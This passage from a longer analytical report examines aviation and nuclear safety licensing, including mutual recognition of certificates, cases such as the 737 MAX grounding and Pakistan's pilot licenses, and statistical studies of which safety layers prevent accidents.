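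Both plants improved, by the NRC's account. Millstone Unit 3 ran acceptably after its restart, and the agency ended its extra inspections at Davis-Besse in 2009 after reviewing 20 outside assessments. In 2010, Davis-Besse found cracks in nozzles on its replacement head, which contained the same crack-prone alloy. This time, inspections found them before they had seriously damaged the head, and the company repaired the nozzles and later installed another head. Every American plant was inspecting its head more closely by then, so the early detection was partly due to the new rules.

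Millstone's later record is mixed. In November 2000, Northeast Utilities reported that two fuel rods were missing from Unit 1's pool. The NRC fined the plant $288,000 in 2002, after Dominion had bought it, and Dominion (2002) said that Northeast Utilities would reimburse the fine in full. In 2015, Dominion reached a settlement of its own over unapproved changes at Unit 2, which suggests that a plant can have problems again after it recovers.

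### Can a regulator shut a large supplier?

One objection to these powers is that the threat to use them is not credible against a company whose customers cannot do without it. If closing the company would cause blackouts, it knows that the regulator will back down.

Millstone is strong evidence against the general claim. Its three units could produce nearly 2,700 megawatts, a large share of Connecticut's electricity, and for more than two years none of them ran. Other power plants made up the difference at considerable expense. The NRC could also let each reactor restart separately, so the company could sell power again before finishing work on all three. The FAA similarly let ValuJet return with nine airplanes.

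But the objection fits Davis-Besse in the autumn of 2001 fairly well. The NRC hesitated to close one 882-megawatt reactor a few weeks early, even though the region could replace its power and did so for two years afterward. A regulator that finds it hard to interrupt a running business may use its strongest power only after the company has stopped for some other reason. Clear shutdown criteria, written in advance, would make it easier for the regulator to resist a last-minute offer.

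In both cases, customers could replace the supplier at some price. To act against a company they could not replace, the regulator would need a way to keep the service running under different managers. Outsiders can take over key posts at a troubled plant, as borrowed teams did at Millstone, but those teams came at the company's invitation and worked while the reactors were shut down.

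## Accepting another country's certificates and licenses

The FAA can ground an American airline because it issued the airline's certificate. But hundreds of foreign airliners land in the United States every day, and the FAA usually has not licensed their pilots, certified their airlines or issued their airworthiness certificates. It relies on foreign regulators to do this properly, and they rely on the FAA in the same way.

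### What the Chicago Convention requires

Countries accept each other's aircraft certificates and crew licenses under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which PacLII, an online law library, reproduces with some later amendments. Under Article 31, every aircraft on an international flight needs an airworthiness certificate from the country where it is registered. Article 32 requires the crew's licenses to be issued or validated by that same country. Article 33 requires other member states to recognize these documents if they were issued or validated under requirements at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline flying from London to Singapore could need separate approvals from every country along the way.

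The standards are in annexes to the treaty. ICAO's Council adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. Annex 1 covers people, Annex 6 operations and Annex 8 aircraft, which roughly matches the three layers of licensing. Article 33 does not mention airlines, but Annex 6 requires states to recognize an airline's certificate if its home country met the annex's standards.

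A country may set stricter rules for its own airlines, but it generally has to accept foreign airlines that meet only ICAO's minimum standards. Under those standards, an airline copilot can fly with a commercial license, which requires 200 flight hours, or 150 in an approved course. A copilot with a few hundred hours can therefore fly passengers into New York for a foreign airline, but the U.S. 1,500-hour rule would bar an American airline from using the same copilot on that route.

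Countries can also depart from the standards, but Article 38 requires them to notify ICAO, which tells the other members. If a country's rules fall below the minimum, the others no longer have to recognize certificates issued under them. Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individuals. A pilot who falls short of the standard must have the shortfall written on the license and needs permission from each foreign country on the route. A country may also refuse to recognize a foreign license held by one of its own citizens for flights over its territory, so people who fail at home can't fly there on an easier license from abroad.

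These provisions work well for differences that a government admits to. A country with good rules that nobody enforces has no difference to file.

Leasing adds a further difficulty because an airplane's country of registration may be thousands of miles from the airline that flies it. Article 83 bis, in force since June 1997 according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, lets the country of registration transfer some of its duties to the airline's home country. According to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2018), it can transfer only duties for the rules of the air, radio licenses, airworthiness certificates and crew licenses, and the two countries can agree to transfer some or all of these. Other countries must respect the transfer once ICAO has published it or one of the two countries has told them directly. An ICAO task force thought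 the article best suited to long leases of an airplane without a crew, since a lease of a few weeks would rarely justify the work.

### Where recognition stops

Article 33 protects visiting foreign airplanes. It doesn't entitle anyone to register those airplanes locally, and it doesn't let a foreign pilot work for a local airline. Countries handle those cases through separate procedures, which repeat part of the original review.

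Countries accept each other's aircraft designs through a procedure called validation. Before an owner can register a new American jet in Canada, the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, normally has to review the FAA's type certificate and decide whether the design also meets Canadian requirements. Bilateral agreements limit how much of the first regulator's work the second repeats. Under the agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, each side accepts many simple design changes without technical review. For a new airliner, the second regulator concentrates on novel features and points where the two sets of rules differ.

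Pilots have to convert their licenses. An American captain can fly an American-registered A320 to Paris under Article 33, but cannot take a job flying the same model for a French airline without a European license, which normally requires more than a dozen theory exams and a flight test. The FAA will issue a private pilot certificate based on a foreign license without a flight test, but generally requires its own tests for commercial and airline certificates. Under an agreement between Canada and the United States, even airline pilots need only a short written test on the differences between the two countries' rules.

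The FAA treats foreign repair stations similarly. It accepts work on American aircraft by approved Canadian maintenance companies without certifying them itself. In much of Europe, it issues certificates but lets the local regulator do most of the inspecting. Elsewhere, it normally sends its own inspectors. The FAA relies most on the regulators it knows best, which makes sense only if it keeps checking that they still deserve that trust.

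### Checking a foreign regulator

ICAO has audited its member states since 1999. Its auditors examine each country's regulator rather than its airlines, and check whether the country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for correcting problems. ICAO publishes the scores and can announce a "significant safety concern" if a country lets license holders operate below the minimum standards. It cannot ground anyone, so other governments decide the consequences.

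The FAA has run its own assessments since 1992 to check whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards for people, operations and aircraft. It puts each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply for new routes to the United States as usual. If the country falls to Category 2, its airlines can generally keep their existing flights under closer inspection but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

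The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban one airline, ban every airline certified in a country, or allow an airline to use only certain aircraft. In 2007, for example, it limited Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) to its Boeing 777s. Since 2016, foreign airlines have also needed authorization from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before they can fly commercially to the EU.

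| Check | What it examines | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | A country's regulator | Published scores and warnings |
| FAA category | A country's regulator | Limits on all of that country's airlines |
| EU ban list | An airline or its regulator | A ban on one airline or all of a country's airlines, or limits on aircraft |
| EASA authorization | A foreign airline, including how well its regulator oversees it | Permission to fly to the EU, which EASA can suspend |

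The FAA uses its rating, and the EU its list, to restrict a country or an airline when there is good reason to doubt many of the licenses and certificates that the country issued or the airline uses. This is the practical choice because an inspector who boards a foreign airliner can read the date on the captain's license and look for worn tires, but cannot tell whether the captain's examination was honest or reconstruct years of maintenance.

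This can be unfair to a well-run airline. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023 because of weaknesses in the Mexican regulator. During that time no Mexican airline could add routes to the United States, however good its maintenance and training, while American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The rating also puts pressure on the government that can fix the regulator, which a penalty on one airline might not do.

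### Who grounded the 737 MAX first

After the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 10, 2019, other regulators had to decide whether to keep trusting the FAA's judgment of the 737 MAX. On March 11, China and Indonesia told their airlines to stop flying it. The FAA sent other regulators a notice saying that the airplane was still airworthy. On March 12, Singapore, Australia and Britain closed their airspace to it, followed by the European Union. That evening, the head of the FAA said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the airplane on March 13, and the United States did the same within hours. Both cited satellite tracking data that showed similarities between this crash and the Lion Air crash of October 2018, and the FAA also cited evidence from the wreckage.

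The FAA, which had certified the airplane and knew the most about it, was among the last regulators to ground it. The FAA defended the delay by saying it needed evidence linking the crashes, and Canada waited for much the same data. Other regulators thought two crashes of a new model within five months were enough reason to ground it. They also had less to lose if they were wrong, because the FAA had led the original certification and Boeing was an American company.

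Orders like China's, which covered the country's own airlines, raised no problem under Article 33. Europe also barred foreign airlines from flying the 737 MAX there, including American ones whose airplanes had valid FAA certificates. Article 33 has no explicit exception for emergencies. A regulator could argue that its duty to recognize a certificate depends on the airplane meeting the minimum standards, and that two similar crashes had put this in doubt. A stricter reading would require governments to admit an airplane they believed to be dangerous until its home regulator agreed that it was.

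The airplane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Canada and Europe took about two months longer to approve its return. They also added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning, which had distracted the crews in both accidents. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, says in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the FAA's approval before the crashes. A second approval of that kind adds almost no safety, since it repeats the first regulator's mistakes. Gradek says Canada now examines foreign designs much more closely, which partly explains why its reviews take longer. EASA likewise decided to do more of its own work on Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X.

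### Pakistan's dubious licenses

On May 22, 2020, a PIA airliner crashed in Karachi, killing 97 people on board. Investigators attributed it to errors by the pilots and air traffic controllers. A month later, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's roughly 860 active pilots had dubious licenses, many because someone else had taken the pilots' exams. Nearly a third of PIA's pilots fell under suspicion, according to Oman Observer's *EU lifts four-year ban on Pakistan state airline* (2024).

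Pakistan's regulator had issued most of these licenses, so a foreign inspector who asked whether one was genuine would usually have learned that it was. Countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia grounded pilots with Pakistani licenses while checking them individually. EASA instead suspended PIA's authorization to fly to the EU, days after Pakistan opened its investigation into the licenses (Reuters, *European Union lifts flight ban on Pakistan airlines*, 2024). In July, the FAA moved Pakistan to Category 2.

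EASA said the Pakistani regulator's ability to certify and oversee airlines "had degraded below acceptable level", according to ch-aviation's *EASA allows Pakistan's PIA, AirBlue to resume Europe flights*. This was a better reason for acting against the airline than the number of suspect pilots, because Pakistan could have withdrawn every doubtful license within weeks, but EASA would have had to trust the same regulator to identify them. Pakistan eventually canceled about 50 licenses and cleared most of the pilots on the minister's list.

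EASA visited Pakistan in late 2023 and lifted the suspension in November 2024. PIA's first flight to Paris left in January 2025, according to AP's *State-run Pakistan International Airlines resumes direct flights to Europe*. The suspension lasted about four and a half years, far longer than it took to sort out the individual licenses, and PIA's honest pilots lost their European routes too. EASA's delay is understandable, because a government can replace a pilot faster than it can rebuild an examination system. But when a ban is long, it is more important for the regulator to say in advance what would end it.

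### Bermuda and the airplanes held in Russia

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian airlines leased hundreds of Western airliners and registered many of them in Bermuda, a British territory. Registration there helped the airplanes gain acceptance at airports worldwide, according to Aviation24.be's *Bermuda CAA suspends certificates of Russian aircraft*. Under an Article 83 bis agreement, Russia oversaw the pilots' licenses and the rules of the air, while Bermuda kept responsibility for airworthiness. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 83bis Agreement Bermuda-Russian Federation* (2022) says the arrangement covered more than 700 aircraft and 30 Russian operators.

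Western sanctions then cut Bermuda off from the information it needed. Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022) lists the effects:

- Boeing, Airbus and other manufacturers could no longer send Russian airlines current safety and maintenance data.
- Western suppliers could not sell them parts.
- Maintenance companies in the EU could do less work on the airplanes.
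- Bermuda's inspectors could not carry out their audits, and the British government advised that travel to Russia was unsafe.
- Some airlines kept flying airplanes after the owners had ended the leases.

Bermuda warned the airlines on March 7 and suspended all the airworthiness certificates just before midnight, Universal Time, on March 12. Any airplane in the air then lost its certificate when it landed. Bermuda suspended the certificates because it could no longer establish that the 700 airplanes were airworthy, not because it had found a particular fault in each one. It would have had no way to collect proof of danger if it had waited for it. Whether the regulator can still establish airworthiness is the right test for a license that other countries must accept without checking.

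The suspension made flying the airplanes illegal under Bermuda's law but could not keep them on the ground in Russia. Russia passed a law allowing airlines to put leased airplanes on its own register. But the Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once, and Bermuda would remove an airplane from its register only if the owner asked. On March 15, the Russian government also moved to suspend the Article 83 bis agreement. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority pointed out that this would return responsibility for the pilots to Bermuda, so a Russian license would no longer be valid for flying these airplanes.

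In April, the EU banned 21 Russian airlines because Russia had knowingly let them fly foreign-owned airplanes without valid airworthiness certificates, and the FAA moved Russia to Category 2. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines for political reasons, so the safety bans had little immediate effect. They will matter more if the political restrictions end, because the airlines will still have to account for years of maintenance done without the manufacturers' support.

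### The threat to decertify Canadian airplanes

In January 2026, President Trump threatened to use certification in a trade dispute. Canada had not approved four business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company that competes with Canada's Bombardier. On January 29, Trump wrote that the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams, and he threatened a 50 percent tariff. AFP's *Trump to ‘decertify’ Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream dispute* (2026) noted that the decertification would appear to include regional jets and Airbus A220s flown by major American airlines, and that it was unclear what legal process he could use.

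The dispute was about type certificates, so Article 33 had little to do with it. Canadian-built airplanes on the American register fly with American airworthiness certificates, so the United States would have been withdrawing its own approval of their designs. American law lets the FAA do that for safety reasons, but nobody had identified an unsafe condition. Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs* reports that White House officials later said the threat applied only to new aircraft. It would therefore not have affected the more than 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft already registered in the United States.

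Canada certified Gulfstream's G500 and G600 on February 15 and the G700 and G800 eight days later. Gradek told The Canadian Press that Transport Canada had worried about fuel freezing in all four models. The FAA also had concerns, and had certified the G700 and G800 under a temporary exemption that gives Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that the planes work properly when ice may form in the fuel system (AP, 2026).

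Canada's transport minister rejected suggestions that political pressure had influenced the approvals. The timing makes that denial hard to accept entirely, because Canada approved the G700 and G800 less than four weeks after the threat and about ten months before the FAA's deadline for the missing proof. Gulfstream may have given Transport Canada enough new evidence in those weeks. But a second regulator's review is useful only if that regulator can refuse approval, and a government that expects to be punished for refusing may stop checking closely.

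Trump's complaint also points to a real risk that a regulator could delay validating a foreign design to protect a manufacturer at home. But he was wrong when he said in August that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream's jets for ten years, since the FAA certified the first of the four models only in 2018. The FAA's exemption also shows that Canada did not invent the icing question. Bilateral agreements could reduce suspicions of protectionism by requiring the second regulator to publish its technical objections and a schedule for resolving them, with confidential design details removed.

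In September, after the approvals and during a wider dispute over tariffs, Trump threatened to ban Bombardier's sales in the United States. He backed down on October 19 in Wichita, Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people, according to The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026). Neither this threat nor the earlier one led the FAA to decertify a Canadian airplane.

### Why nuclear licenses stop at the border

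In nuclear power, countries do not recognize one another's reactor or operator licenses. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to report on their plants and review one another's reports, but leaves licensing to each country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, publishes safety standards and sends teams to review national regulators that invite them. A good review does not oblige other countries to accept that regulator's decisions.

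The main reason is that airliners cross borders every day, so aviation could hardly work without recognition, while a power reactor normally stays in one place. The people who live near it bear most of the risk, and their government has to oversee it for decades. Operator licenses would be hard to recognize abroad anyway, because an American license usually covers only one plant. But a serious accident can still affect other countries, as fallout from Chernobyl did across Europe in 1986, and those countries cannot refuse the reactor a license.

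Design reviews are easier to share, and repeating them can take years. In 2006, the NRC certified a version of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, the type later built at Vogtle. Britain's nuclear regulators began assessing a later version in 2007 and still had 51 issues to resolve in 2011. They finished in 2017, after Westinghouse had paused the work for several years while it looked for a British customer.

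In September 2025, the British and American governments agreed that if one country's regulator has already assessed a reactor design, the other's can use that work instead of starting again. The governments hope to finish design reviews within two years, down from three or four, and site licensing within one. Each regulator still makes its own decision, so the arrangement is closer to validation in aviation than to recognition under Article 33.

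Test results and calculations should be fairly easy to share, but conclusions will be harder. British law requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the company can have to make further improvements even after a design meets a numerical limit. The NRC mostly asks whether a design meets its regulations. An American finding that a cooling system complies may therefore not show that the risk is low enough under British law, even if the test data behind the finding are sound.

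British reviewers may also depend on American reviews done faster than before, because Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. If they mainly check that the NRC has finished its work, they will repeat its mistakes, as Canada repeated the FAA's with the 737 MAX. They could instead use the time they save to examine the design's new features and the questions the NRC found hardest.

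## Measuring which layer prevents accidents

A regulator that accepts a foreign license or drops one of its own is relying on an uncertain estimate of how much that license improves safety. The most direct test would be to abolish one layer of licensing, keep the others and count the accidents, but no government is likely to try this with airliners or reactors. Researchers instead compare airlines, power plants and periods that differ in relevant ways. These comparisons can show how much good airplane design or good management matters. They show less about what licensing adds, because nearly all the people, companies and products compared are licensed.

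### Why accident records are hard to read

IATA (2026) puts the worldwide rate for 2021–2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, a country with a million flights a year has about a 40 percent chance of going five years without a fatal accident. If its government introduced a new license at the start of those five years, it would probably take credit for a result that could be due to chance.

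The counts also depend on definitions. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten the year before, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. IATA counted eight, up from seven. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) includes accidents that kill people on the ground or in another aircraft, which may explain part of the gap. A reform judged by that one year could look like a success or a failure, depending on which count was used.

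Investigators' verdicts don't show which layer prevents accidents, because they don't cover the flights on which a pilot dealt with a problem and landed normally. Investigators often blame pilots, but this doesn't mean pilots are the weak layer. The pilot is usually the last person who could have prevented a crash, so a pilot's failure will appear in many accident reports even if pilots catch nearly every hazard that reaches them.

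### An invented example

Suppose a hazard causes an accident only if it gets past three layers, which miss it 10, 5 and 2 percent of the time. If the layers fail independently, all three miss it once in 10,000 times (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02). The third layer has failed in every accident, so investigators could blame it every time, although it is the best of the three. Removing it would make accidents 50 times as common, while removing the first would make them 10 times as common and removing the second 20 times.

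Now suppose that 1 percent of companies are so badly run that each of their layers misses half of all hazards. At those companies, one hazard in eight causes an accident. The overall risk becomes:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.125 ≈ 0.00135

This is about 13.5 times the original risk, and the badly run companies account for about 93 percent of it.

| Layer removed | Accidents per 10,000 hazards, all companies well run | Accidents per 10,000 hazards, 1% badly run |
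|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13.5 |
| First (misses 10%) | 10 | 34.9 |
| Second (misses 5%) | 20 | 44.8 |
| Third (misses 2%) | 50 | 74.5 |

When the bad companies are included, removing the third layer multiplies the risk by 5.5 instead of 50, but it adds 61 accidents per 10,000 hazards instead of 49. The layer would therefore seem to have become less important in a study that reported ratios, but more important in one that reported the number of added accidents.

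The example also suggests that a regulator should focus on the badly run companies. Bringing them up to the normal standard would cut total risk by about 93 percent, while halving the third layer's misses at the well-run companies would cut it by less than 4 percent. But badly run companies are hard to find. If each company meets one such hazard a year, a badly run one has about an even chance of going five years without an accident. Davis-Besse had only green ratings while acid was corroding its reactor head. Nobody knows what share of real companies are this bad, but an industry-wide average could easily hide them.

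### Aircraft design and warning systems

The largest measured differences in aviation come from the airplane. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, and the fourth has fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and flight envelope protection, which keeps the pilot from stalling or overstressing the airplane. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports no fatal loss-of-control accidents in fourth-generation jets in the ten years to 2025. Their rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroyed an airplane was 89 percent lower than that of third-generation jets. The fourth-generation figures cover more than 293 million flights, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

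The difference could also arise because newer jets go to airlines with more money and better training. Looking at accidents that envelope protection can't prevent, such as collisions with vehicles on the ground, would help test this. If those accidents fell just as much, better airlines would be the more likely cause. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because it pioneered envelope protection in airliners. It classifies the 737 MAX as third-generation, so both MAX crashes count against the older technology.

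Even if the technology accounts for all of the safety improvement, this is weak evidence that type certification prevents accidents. Regulators certified jets of both generations, and manufacturers chose to add envelope protection, which American rules don't require.

Warning systems are better evidence for regulation because the FAA made them compulsory. It required ground proximity warnings on large airliners in the 1970s, after a TWA jet hit a ridge near Washington, killing 92 people. The early systems measured only the distance to the ground directly below and gave little notice of a steep slope ahead, so the FAA later required airlines to install a version with a stored terrain map by 2005. After an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the FAA also required collision warning systems on large airliners by the end of 1993.

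Since then, working airliners have flown into the ground or other airplanes much less often. The effect of these systems is easier to judge than that of a new generation of aircraft, because old and new airplanes had to meet the same deadlines. But navigation, radar and approach procedures improved during the same decades, so not all of the decline is due to the systems.

Warning systems also depend on pilots to respond. In 2010, the crew of an Airblue jet near Islamabad failed to act on repeated terrain warnings, and all 152 people on board died. Collision warning systems don't issue instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is near the ground. The regional jet that collided with an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 was too low to receive such an instruction.

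The FAA put both requirements in its operating rules for airlines. It used its power over the organization to improve the product, so no statistic could show how much of the benefit came from each layer.

### Longer reviews of nuclear plants

The nuclear study *Uranium Triangle* (2022) comes closer to testing a license itself. It compares how long American reactors waited for their operating licenses with how they performed afterward. Reactors with longer reviews later had fewer of the safety events that operators must report to the NRC, and the result held up under many statistical controls.

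Longer reviews may have found more problems. A long review could also mean that a plant was finished later, under newer standards, or that its owner faced determined opponents and took more care. The study also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in participation by state governments was associated with a 9 percent longer review. State intervention might have improved the review or only delayed it.

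Even if the longer reviews helped, it isn't clear which layer they strengthened, because the NRC could have used the extra time to correct the design, the company's procedures or both.

### Airlines inside and outside the audit program

In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. This gap is limited evidence that examining organizations prevents accidents, because airlines that expect to pass the audit are more likely to apply. Airlines in both groups also hold government certificates, so comparing the groups doesn't measure how well those certificates prevent accidents.

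The two groups also fly different aircraft. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, and jets had 1.03. IATA says the unaudited airlines mainly fly turboprops. Its own rates don't quite support that, since they imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide, less than half of the roughly 8.2 million flights by unaudited airlines. Still, if those airlines made all the turboprop flights, and every flight carried the average risk for its type, they would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights. The aircraft alone could therefore explain almost the entire gap.

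The audit may still make some difference. From 2021 to 2025, IATA's members, nearly all of which are on the register, had 1.16 accidents per million turboprop flights, compared with 3.70 for all airlines. Part of this gap is probably geographic, because African airlines had 14.4 accidents per million turboprop flights in those years. A fair test would compare audited and unaudited airlines that fly similar airplanes from similar airports.

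Deaths are an even less reliable measure. IATA's fatality risk for the unaudited airlines was zero in 2024 and 0.45 per million flights in 2025. The unaudited airlines would have appeared safer than the audited ones in a comparison that used only the 2024 figures.

### Airline finances

The FAA checks a new airline's finances partly because a company that runs short of money may skimp on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this idea with data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used the earlier year so that losses caused by an accident would not be mistaken for its cause.

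Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes over time that affected all airlines. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The main estimate was imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the link between profits and safety was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that good management alone explains both.

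The effect was concentrated among smaller airlines. When each airline was compared with itself over time, the same rise in profits was associated with about a fifth fewer accidents at the small airlines, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that the FAA might watch large airlines more closely and leave them less room to cut corners, in which case the lack of a link would be a sign that oversight works. Another possible explanation is that large airlines can more easily borrow money to get through a bad year.

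Rose had more data on incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, but among large airlines, the more profitable ones reported more. Rose trusted the accident data more because a careful airline may report incidents that a careless one ignores.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, reached a different conclusion. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. Madsen doubts that managers near a target consciously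 decide to cut safety spending to reach it.

Both studies suggest that financial pressure affects safety, but Rose's results point to inspecting small airlines that are losing money, while Madsen's point to inspecting airlines that have almost reached their goal. Neither study used data from the past 18 years, and the American industry has since merged into a few large companies.

### What happened when reactors changed owners

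From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's power reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. These sales were a useful natural experiment on the organization layer, because the owner changed while the reactor, and presumably many of its workers, stayed the same. Critics had warned that the new owners would put profit ahead of safety.

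In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences. She measured how safety changed at the reactors that were sold, then subtracted the change over the same period at those that were not, which removes improvements common to the whole industry. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also produced more electricity.

Hausman counted unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious NRC enforcement actions. A London School of Economics (2014) summary of her work calls the estimates noisy because these events are rare, although the results held up under several versions of the analysis. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* later reexamined unplanned shutdowns after correcting problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded.

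Together, the two studies give little evidence that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but they don't firmly establish that the new owners made them safer. Shutdowns are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because an owner that loses money whenever the reactor stops has a reason both to maintain it well and to keep it running when it should stop.

The sales could not show the effect of the license itself, because both the old and new owners were licensees and the NRC had to approve each transfer. If the NRC rejected weak buyers or discouraged them from bidding, licensing would have prevented the failures that the studies looked for.

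### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Millstone and Davis-Besse both had to show that their safety culture had improved before they could restart. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested whether culture is related to how plants perform. The researchers, who worked for the NRC and INPO, used 2,876 survey responses collected from 63 nuclear sites in 2010. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance that year and the next.

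Sites with better culture scores tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Culture scores therefore accounted for about 14 percent of the variation between sites in the first year and 7 percent in the second. Poor scores in 2010 were also associated with closer NRC oversight in 2011, although the link with oversight in 2010 was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the idea that a weak culture comes before other trouble.

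Morrow and colleagues warn that a single survey can't establish cause and effect. For example, workers may give their company worse marks because the reactor has just shut down unexpectedly. The researchers also calculated 220 correlations, comparing the overall score and nine parts of it with 11 measures in each of two years. About 11 of these would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. Far more than 11 did, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but it could easily explain individual results.

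Culture scores weren't significantly linked to workplace injuries in either year. A company that prevents falls and burns doesn't necessarily look after its reactor equally well, which is a reason not to judge a licensee by its injury rates.

### Flight hours and training

American airlines have had too few fatal crashes for accident counts to show whether the 1,500-hour rule worked, so researchers have looked at how new pilots perform in training. The Pilot Source Study (2010), by researchers at several American universities with flight programs, covered more than 2,000 pilots hired by regional airlines before the rule. Those hired with 500 to 1,000 flight hours were among the best performers, as were former flight instructors and graduates of accredited college programs.

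This result calls for some caution because the universities sell the kind of training that came out well, and an airline may hire someone with 600 hours only if that person is impressive in other ways. Passing an airline's course also doesn't show that a pilot will avoid a crash ten years later. Even so, if flight hours measured readiness well, the pilots with the most hours should have needed the least help.

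The evidence on crew training has a similar gap. Since about 1980, airlines have taught crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information, divide work and challenge a captain who is making a mistake. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke, Bowers and Wilson, 2001) reviewed 58 studies of this training. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better in exercises, but the studies could not establish whether it reduced accidents. It probably does, since crews have crashed after one pilot noticed a problem and the other did not respond, but nobody has been able to measure by how much.

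The best opportunity to measure the effect of reactor operator training came after Three Mile Island. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) analyzed unplanned outages with a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how the chance of an event at each moment depends on a plant's characteristics and history. They linked these outages to safety because most begin with a sudden reactor shutdown that puts great stress on equipment. They found that the risk of an outage fell after the accident.

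But operators' examinations, simulators, emergency procedures and control rooms all changed within a few years, and INPO began its inspections. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of the operators' new training. Utilities also wanted fewer outages because outages cost money.

In the safety culture survey, sites where workers rated their training highly tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010, with a correlation of −0.46, but the correlation shrank to −0.09 the next year. Good training should not lose its effect that quickly, so the first figure probably overstated the relationship or the second understated it. Each site has so few shutdowns that bad luck at a couple of plants can change the result.

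### How much safer both industries have become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra studied the risk of dying on a commercial flight anywhere in the world. They found that it had roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Their figures, several of which MIT News gives in another item, are:

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
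|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

More recent figures are less encouraging. IATA's fatality risk was 0.12 per million flights, or about one in 8 million, in both 2016–2020 and 2021–2025. This measure isn't directly comparable with the table, because it gives a flight with 20 people the same weight as one with 300. The risk rose to 0.17 in 2025, when 394 people died on board, 241 of them on Air India flight 171. Fatal accidents have become less frequent, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. A few severe crashes can raise the fatality risk even as fatal accidents become rarer, so it is too early to say that the long decline has stopped.

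The clearest trend in nuclear power is the fall in unplanned shutdowns. American reactors averaged several a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the 2010s. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade group, NEI, also describes steady improvement over two decades. It credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong NRC, INPO and regulation based on risk. NEI is not a neutral source, but its list shows that several explanations fit the same trend.

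Estimated core-damage frequency, the other common measure, comes from a risk model. The NRC's benchmark is less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year, and many American plants now estimate a few chances in 100,000. The accident record is a weak test of these numbers. Suppose about 100 reactors have run for the 47 years since Three Mile Island. If the true risk were one in 10,000, the chance of no further meltdown would be about 63 percent, and if the risk were ten times lower, it would be about 95 percent. A clean record therefore favors the lower estimate only slightly.

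A risk estimate can fall because a company has improved the plant or because its engineers have replaced a cautious assumption with a more realistic one. The estimate also excludes any hazard missing from the model, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Explanations outside licensing

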